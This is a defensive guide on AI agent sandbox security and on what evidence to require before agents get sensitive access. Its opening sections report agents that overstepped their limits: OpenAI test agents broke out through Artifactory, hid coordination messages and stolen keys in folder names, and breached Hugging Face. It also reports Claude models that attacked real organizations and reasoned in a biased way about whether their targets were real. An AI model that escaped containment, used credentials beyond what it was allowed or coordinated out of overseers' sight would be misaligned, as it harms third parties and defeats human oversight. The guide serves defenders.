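OpenAI's later technical report describes an agent that, on July 9, gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then exploited Artifactory and got out. The network controls still worked after the agent had broken through an inner barrier, but they couldn't stop it from going through a service they were designed to allow.

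OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May, agents in other work had made Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them, and an internal team noticed an agent with access it shouldn't have had. On June 26, agents used another flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

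Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable on July 4, and investigators found that someone had taken it over. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and restricted the requests that agents could send. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. The repairs fixed known flaws but left Artifactory connected to the outside, so agents needed only one more flaw to reach the internet again.

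The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. They found its users' passwords and keys exposed online and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. The company reported that the attacker had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models. It closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

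OpenAI's two accounts of the escape differ. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described models moving from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. In its later technical report, OpenAI described Artifactory as the main way out and treated the agents' attacks on its other infrastructure as separate. The technical report deserves more weight because it rests on a longer investigation. It also changes the lesson for other operators, because stronger barriers between machines would not have closed the route through Artifactory.

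On July 20, OpenAI stopped the test, required microVMs for this kind of research and at first blocked all outbound traffic. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog confirmed it had fixed the flaw the agents used to get out. OpenAI is also adding two independent layers of network isolation and prohibiting high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service.

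The ban on indirect access matters most here. A microVM might have kept the agent from taking over the machine running its sandbox, but code inside the microVM could still have sent requests to Artifactory.

Most companies can't remove their package service, because their agents have to install software. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends blocking any functions that ordinary downloads don't need and letting the service connect only to the package sources it serves. It also recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the open internet.

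Limiting the list of package sources is good advice, but the service also has to refuse requests that send data out, because public package sources accept uploads as well as downloads.

### Credentials

The agents first accessed Artifactory with a credential that OpenAI had given to many research tasks for downloading packages, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. The credential also let them write files, and from May onward agents working on unrelated tasks used it to leave one another messages. One of the earliest was a request for a missing file. Later messages contained attack methods and stolen keys.

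The same credential became a starting point for the June takeover, in which a flaw let agents turn ordinary access into administrator rights. OpenAI removed the credential from new work in early July. This was only a partial fix, because agents could still create folders in Artifactory without it, and they wrote their messages in the folder names.

An exposed key can also keep working after the break-in ends. On July 19, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Operators therefore have to replace every key an intruder might have copied, even after deleting the intruder's accounts.

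A safer design keeps long-lived keys out of the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can add the keys on the host, to approved requests only. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited, single-session token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

While harmful code runs, it can still use any access the session has. Tuttle therefore recommends narrow permissions, such as letting an agent submit results to a service but not read anything else there.

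### A connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organizations.

An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models therefore didn't need a new flaw to get out, a contrast that Anthropic itself draws with OpenAI's case.

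The incidents still caused harm. In one, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organization's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before the package source removed it. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that had occurred in January. Its first search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. All four incidents came from tests that the same partner had built with the same kind of configuration mistake.

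Security reviewers could have found no fault in the isolation software and still missed this mistake. Trying to open a connection from inside the environment before the tests would have exposed it at once. Anthropic lists checks of internet access, live monitoring and closer reading of the records among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The same connection test would have falsely reassured OpenAI, because its network refused direct connections. To find the problem, someone had to attack the permitted service and see what it could reach. Operators need both tests. The connection test takes seconds, so they can repeat it before every run.

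Anthropic also changed its mind about the models' part in the incidents. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended). By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and used biased reasoning about whether their targets were real.

One model stopped when it recognized that it had broken into a real company's system. But when researchers reran that model from points in the recorded run, it usually continued the attack, so an operator can't count on a model to detect that the network is open and hold back.

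Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began the search. It has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

### Programs that later read the agent's files

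An agent with no network connection still leaves files behind, and programs outside the sandbox may act on them. Those programs have full access to the user's account and treat the project folder as trusted. OpenAI acknowledged this risk for Codex when it described how an agent could alter a package that the user's editor later runs.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from Pillar Security, reported seven ways around the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Most of the seven relied on files that trusted programs on the host later ran or loaded.

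The suppliers fixed five of the seven flaws, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a Codex flaw it rated high severity. Google lowered the rating of the other two, both in Antigravity, because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project that contained hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google then took no further action.

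Google's condition is real, but it is easily met with a coding tool because developers often open unfamiliar projects. Someone who uses Antigravity to open such projects should give the two findings more weight than Google did.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that products ask for approval when an agent changes a file that can start a program, and suggest running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. Restricting helper programs is more dependable, because the approval rule needs a complete list of files that can start a program, and any new editor extension may add to that list. Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the suppliers' repairs confirm that most of the findings were genuine.

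The agent itself may read saved files in a later session. Many products keep notes, instructions or memory between sessions, and Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved in them returns each time the agent starts. A fresh virtual machine for each session doesn't prevent this if the product attaches the same saved files to it.

A company's security software may also be unable to see inside the sandbox. Customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring tools couldn't see inside Cowork, and the answer was that the virtual machine confining Claude also blocked those tools. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event records afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

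### What a review's scope must name

A review whose scope names only the isolation layer would have left out almost every failure in this section. A review of the whole sandbox has to name the following parts in its scope, in enough detail for readers to tell whether the reviewers tested them.

| Part | What the scope must name |
|---|---|
| Startup code | Everything the product reads or runs before the user agrees to trust a project |
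| Shared folders | The host folders within reach, the rights to each, and the code that handles links |
| Network proxy | Where it runs, what it checks besides the destination, and who can change its rules |
| Allowed services | Each service's version, the actions it accepts and the networks it can reach |
| Credentials | The keys within reach, what each one permits, and which sessions share it |
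| Host programs | The programs that read files the agent can write, and whether those files can make them run code |

Allowed services are the hardest to include in a review, because other companies often make them. Reviewers of OpenAI's environment could reasonably have declined to audit all of Artifactory. They could still have assumed that an agent had taken it over and tested how far the agent could get, without having to find a flaw in Artifactory. That test would have revealed the internet connection. A report that excludes a service should therefore state whether the reviewers treated it as trustworthy or as already under an attacker's control.

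The scope must also identify the actual deployment, including any part a partner operates. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up, and reviewing either company's software alone might not have revealed the misunderstanding.

Parts can also move across the boundary after a review. In Cowork's first design, the program that directs Claude's work ran inside the virtual machine, along with the local connectors that link Claude to other software. Anthropic moved that program to the host because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed. It moved the connectors too, partly because some needed to work with programs on the host.

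Anthropic believes that moving the main program has minimal effect, since the code Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. But the connectors now run like any other software on the user's computer, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow. A review of the first design would have examined the connectors as sandboxed code, so it would be of little use for judging the risk they pose on the host, even if the virtual machine software had not changed.

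## What evidence to require before granting access to sensitive systems

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants a coding agent to find out why the shop sometimes charges customers twice. The relevant records are in the customer database. A settings file in the project folder holds a password that gives access to read, change and delete everything in that database. The developer's only sandbox is at an early stage, and no outsider has reviewed it.

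Before granting access, the developer can list what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed, identify the attacker, remove any access the task doesn't need, and then ask for evidence in proportion to the harm still possible. Removing access before asking for evidence reduces how much evidence the developer needs.

In May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this strictly would keep the agent away from real customer records. But the agencies also recommend controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval, so they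 evidently expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on more detailed controls. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. Until NIST finishes, developers have to assemble their own requirements.

### List what the agent could reach

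The first part of the list covers what the agent can use without escaping the sandbox, which here means the project folder, the database password and every site on the egress allowlist. The second part covers what an escape would add, such as the developer's cloud keys and other machines on the office network.

In the shop's case, harmful code could cause the worst outcome without escaping the sandbox, by using the password to copy or delete every customer's records. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, points out that a permanent database password and a reusable network key made the July break-in at Hugging Face more damaging.

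The model's provider belongs on the list too. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sends the provider the user's prompts and the files Claude reads, with or without a sandbox. The shop therefore has to decide whether it may share customer records with that company.

### Name the attacker

The agent might empty a table by mistake. A malicious package might search for passwords. Any customer could plant instructions for the agent in a delivery note or complaint, because these end up in the database it reads. A more determined attacker might use a capable agent to attack the sandbox for hours.

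The developer can compare these attackers with the sandbox's published threat model. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for agents that handle unpublished security reports, is a good example because it states what it doesn't cover. The setup protects against an agent that reads a password file to be helpful, opportunistic instructions hidden in a report, and keys inherited from the user's session. It does not protect against an attacker who already knows that the project folder contains a secret. The shop's folder contains a password, which the developer would have to move before relying on a setup like this.

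### Remove access the task doesn't need

Instead of handing over the password, the developer could keep the same sandbox and fill a test database with synthetic data (invented customers and orders). Alternatively, the developer could use a reviewed sandbox and put a small service between the agent and the real database.

| | Early-stage sandbox with the full password | Same sandbox with synthetic data | Reviewed sandbox with a limited service |
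|---|---|---|---|
| Harm possible without an escape | Theft, alteration or deletion of every record | Loss of invented records | Theft of the records the service returns |
| Harm an escape would add | Access to everything on the host | Access to everything on the host | Access to everything on the host |
| Value of stolen database access | Lasts until someone changes the password | None | Lasts until the session's access expires |
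| Faults the agent can study | All | Those that invented data can reproduce | Most, including those that depend on real orders |

Synthetic data protects the real records but not the rest of the laptop, so the developer should run the early-stage sandbox on a spare machine or a disposable cloud server that holds no keys and can't reach the office network. They should also generate the records from the database's structure, because a copy of the production data with the names removed may still identify people.

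If the fault doesn't appear in the invented data, the developer can try the limited service. It runs outside the sandbox and holds the database login, so the agent can send requests without seeing the password. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for databases and other services that need a login. For this task, the service could return only the orders involved in double charges, leave out names and card numbers, stop working after an hour and log every request.

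The database account behind the service should have read-only permission. Searching each request for forbidden words is weaker protection, because an attacker could probably phrase a harmful request differently. Magpie's developers call their own rules of this kind advisory for the same reason.

Read-only access can still be too broad. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that used its legitimate access to a gym's booking system to cancel a stranger's reservation. The system limited which functions the agent could call but not whose bookings it could change, so the agent could do this without escaping any sandbox. The shop's service similarly has to limit whose orders the agent can read, or harmful code could copy the whole database one permitted request at a time.

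### When to reduce access and when to wait for a review

A review of the early-stage sandbox would not solve the shop's main problem, because harmful code could use the password without escaping the sandbox. A review can also take months from start to publication, as KubeVirt's did, and the developer could prepare synthetic data much sooner.

Limiting the records an agent can reach can greatly reduce the expected loss from a theft. Suppose the database holds records on 200,000 customers and the double charges affected 200. The expected number of stolen records is the chance of a theft multiplied by the number of records within reach. A service limited to the 200 affected customers cuts the number within reach by a factor of 1,000. A review would have to make theft 1,000 times less likely to achieve the same reduction with the whole database exposed, and no review described in earlier sections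 supports such a claim. The calculation assumes that all records are equally sensitive and that harmful code can't use the service to reach the others.

Waiting makes sense when the task needs dangerous access. If the shop wanted the agent to refund customers automatically, synthetic data could help with development, but the finished system would need permission to move real money. Waiting also makes sense when the developer can't keep valuable files or network connections away from the host, because an escape would be serious even if the task used only synthetic data.

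### Three levels of evidence

The table matches evidence to the most serious access that remains. Each level includes the requirements of the levels to its left.

| Evidence | Disposable data | Private code or personal data | Production systems or powerful credentials | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Agent mistakes and malicious packages | Planted instructions and deliberate theft | A capable agent searching for new flaws for hours | Agencies recommend threat models; the levels are inference |
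| Enforcement | The operating system limits files and network access | Long-lived keys stay outside, and no program can avoid the network filter | gVisor or a microVM, and a separate service that checks each operation | Partly Anthropic and CoSAI; the levels are inference |
| Outside review | None | A public review of the isolation layer, and an outsider's check of the policy code and proxy | A review of the whole deployment and a retest of serious findings | Agencies recommend reviews of privileged systems; the rest is inference |
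| Patching | A current version | No known exploitable flaw, and a stated time for adopting fixes | Measured patch times, and a named workaround when a fix is late | CoSAI; the levels are inference |
| Testing | Acceptance tests after setup | Acceptance tests before each run | Attacks by people and capable agents, some starting inside the first barrier | Agencies and CoSAI; the last condition is inference |
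| Logging | A record of the session | Allowed and denied requests, stored where the agent can't write | Live alerts and tamper-evident records | Agencies and CoSAI; the levels are inference |
| Recovery | Delete the sandbox | Revoke access and replace exposed keys | A rehearsed plan to stop the agent, cut off access and restore data | Agencies recommend rehearsal; the levels are inference |

The shop's first arrangement belongs in the production column because of the password. With synthetic data, it belongs in the disposable column if the host is disposable too. The limited service belongs in the middle column. Its code still needs care, because an agent that took over the service could read whatever the service's database account can read.

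The agencies ask for regular third-party reviews of "privileged architectures", a request that best fits the production column. They don't set a minimum length for these reviews or ask for a retest. Both matter because, as the runc review showed, a short review can end in a favorable verdict on software with serious flaws.

Operating-system enforcement is the minimum even for disposable data. NVIDIA explains that an application can inspect a command before it runs but can't control the programs the command launches. Operating-system controls also cover those programs.

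The agencies illustrate the risk behind the logging requirement with an invented case. A company gives an agent broad permission to install updates, a malicious insider asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Without write access to the logs, the agent could not have changed them. For the production level, CoSAI also wants tamper-evident logs, which let a reader detect changes without trusting whoever stores them.

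### Defaults to check in Docker's and Anthropic's products

A sandbox may offer every control in the table but leave some of them off by default. Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in its own microVM, and Claude Code both have defaults that would matter to the shop.

| Product | Default behavior | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | The usual start command lets the agent read, change and delete anything in the current folder | Use clone mode, or share no folder |
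| Docker Sandboxes | Programs in the sandbox can ask the host to authenticate with the developer's SSH keys | Turn off SSH agent forwarding if the task doesn't need it |
| Docker Sandboxes | The list of allowed sites includes broad entries such as every Google API | Remove entries the task doesn't need |
| Claude Code | Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including cloud and SSH keys | Deny access to folders that hold keys |
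| Claude Code | If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it after a warning | Set `failIfUnavailable` to `true` |
| Claude Code | A command that the sandbox blocks can run outside it if the user approves | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` |

Docker's clone mode could easily mislead the shop's developer. The agent works on a private copy of the project and can't alter the original, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the original folder stays readable inside the sandbox, including files that Git ignores. The agent could still read a database password in a settings file, even though Docker keeps the keys it manages itself on the host.

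The developer may also want to connect the agent to the database through a local connector that uses MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Docker runs such connectors on the host, outside the microVM, with the host's permissions. This keeps the password out of the sandbox, but a flaw in the connector could let the agent reach the developer's own files. Running the connector on a separate machine would limit that damage.

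Documentation doesn't always make clear what a default is. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a store of reusable agent instructions, shared between sandboxes, as read-only by default. A diagram explanation elsewhere in Docker's documentation describes the same store as writable unless the user opts out. An agent with write access can change the instructions that agents in other sandboxes follow, so a developer who doesn't need the store should turn it off.

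The University of Cambridge suggests starting Docker Sandboxes with a network profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else, then adding sites for each project. This is a sensible start for ordinary coding, but if a sandbox can read customer records, even the common services need checking because some accept uploads.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It covers shell commands, but the built-in file tools, connectors and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The runtime is still a beta research preview, so it needs the same scrutiny as other early-stage software.

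Companies can set these options centrally, but employees may be able to loosen them. The University of Vermont warns that rules that allow reads override rules that deny them, so users can expand what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a setting that prevents this, but says there is no equivalent for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can always add to that list.

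### Acceptance tests

Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime can start normally without loading the user's settings, so a developer has to test the restrictions directly. The tests below use invented data and a server the developer controls, so a failed restriction does no harm.

| Test | Safe setup | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden read | A new file of invented text outside the project | The agent can't obtain the text |
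| Forbidden write | An attempt to create an empty file outside the project | No new file appears on the host |
| Forbidden connection | The developer's own web server, left off the allowlist | The server receives nothing |
| Forbidden change to data | An invented customer in a test copy of the database | The record stays the same |
| Another customer's data | A second invented customer with no double charge | The service refuses |
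| Expired access | A permitted request, repeated after the time limit | The service refuses |

Every test needs a comparison that should succeed. Before testing a forbidden read, the developer should open the forbidden file from outside the sandbox, then have the agent open a permitted file from inside it. This matters most on Linux. Magpie's developers explain that bubblewrap hides forbidden files from the sandbox, so the agent gets the message that no such file exists. A tester who mistyped the file's name would get the same message and might record a pass. On a Mac, a blocked read usually produces the message that the operation is not permitted.

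The developer should try the forbidden read and write with both a shell command and the agent's built-in file tools. Claude Code uses different controls for the two, so one attempt may fail while the other succeeds. For the connection test, the web server's log is better evidence than an error message inside the sandbox, because a request can reach the server even if the reply doesn't get back.

Each denied attempt should also appear in a log that the agent can't alter. The file tests may fail this requirement on Linux, because a sandbox that hides a file may have no refusal to record. A log of every command and file request would be a reasonable substitute, since an investigator could still find the attempt. At the production level, the developer should check that an alert reaches a person and measure how long that takes.

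CoSAI recommends automated checks of this kind before every run. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic's changes after its incidents include verifying isolation before every evaluation. These checks catch only missing or misconfigured restrictions, so they don't replace attack tests on the sandbox and the services it may contact.

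### Questions for a supplier

A customer can't test everything from outside. These questions cover most of what remains:

- Where have you promised in writing to treat an escape as a vulnerability, and which attackers does the promise cover?
- Which version and settings did outsiders review, what did they leave out, and can we read the full report?
- Which parts of the product run outside the sandbox?
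- What can the agent read, contact and log in to before we change any settings?
- What happens to the agent's commands if the sandbox can't start?
- How many days did you take to adopt each of the last three security fixes to your isolation layer?
- Where do you record denied requests, and who can change those records?
- How would you stop an agent and cancel its access, and when did you last practice doing so?
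- Which changes will you tell us about before you release them?

Useful answers contain dates, version numbers and documents. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, an unsigned guide, pairs each promise about a sandbox with the evidence that would support it. For a supplier's promise that only one chosen file can leave the sandbox, for example, it lists a record of exports and a test of a forbidden connection.

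A supplier's promise of "zero CVEs" deserves little weight. CoSAI argues that no supplier can keep such a promise and that customers should ask instead for measured patch times and the absence of known exploitable flaws. If a supplier won't share a review report, the customer should normally choose the level of access as if the review didn't exist.

### Changes that call for a new review

The agencies describe a hypothetical company that checked its purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on it. An attacker who took over a minor tool in its workflow then gained the purchasing agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

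After a routine update, the developer can repeat the acceptance tests instead of arranging another full review. If a shared folder, allowed site, connector or credential has been added, the developer should also recheck what the agent can reach. Magpie's developers check their allowlist whenever they add a tool and recommend checking the user's connectors every three months.

An outsider should review the sandbox again when a change undermines something the last reviewers relied on. Such changes include replacing the isolation layer, rewriting the proxy, moving a component from the sandbox to the host, and having customers share a machine for the first time. The new review can often cover only the changed parts. A serious escape in a similar product is another good reason for a review, because both products may contain the same mistake.

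A more capable model calls for new attack tests even if the sandbox hasn't changed, as Claude Mythos Preview's escapes showed.

A new task can matter as much as new software. If the agent finds the cause of the double charges and the shop then asks it to correct the affected orders, the agent needs write access, which moves the work into the production column. The safest option is to let the agent write a correction script against synthetic data and have a person review and run it. If the shop wants the agent to make the changes itself, the agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions and a gradual increase in access, with a way to reverse mistakes.

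### What small projects can afford

A review of 20 person-days, like CRI-O's, would cost $30,000 at an illustrative rate of $1,500 a day. The maintainer of a free sandbox is unlikely to have that much, and requiring such a review for work on disposable data would be a poor use of money.

A small project can keep the cost down by building on a reviewed isolation layer and writing as little of its own code as possible. Outside reviewers could then spend five days on the policy code, proxy and folder sharing, where many of the known failures occurred, which would cost $7,500 at the same rate. The maintainer could also ask an organization that funds open-source reviews for help. Attack tests with an AI model can be even cheaper, but they aren't an independent review if the maintainer runs them.

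The company that wants to connect the sandbox to a production system can often afford a security review more easily than the maintainer can, and it has more to lose. It can commission the review itself and share the findings with the project.

A developer working alone may not be able to justify even the limited service. In the shop's case, the developer can run the database queries, remove the names and card numbers from the results, and give the agent only what remains. This is slower, and the developer may leave out a detail that matters, but the agent needs no connection to the database.
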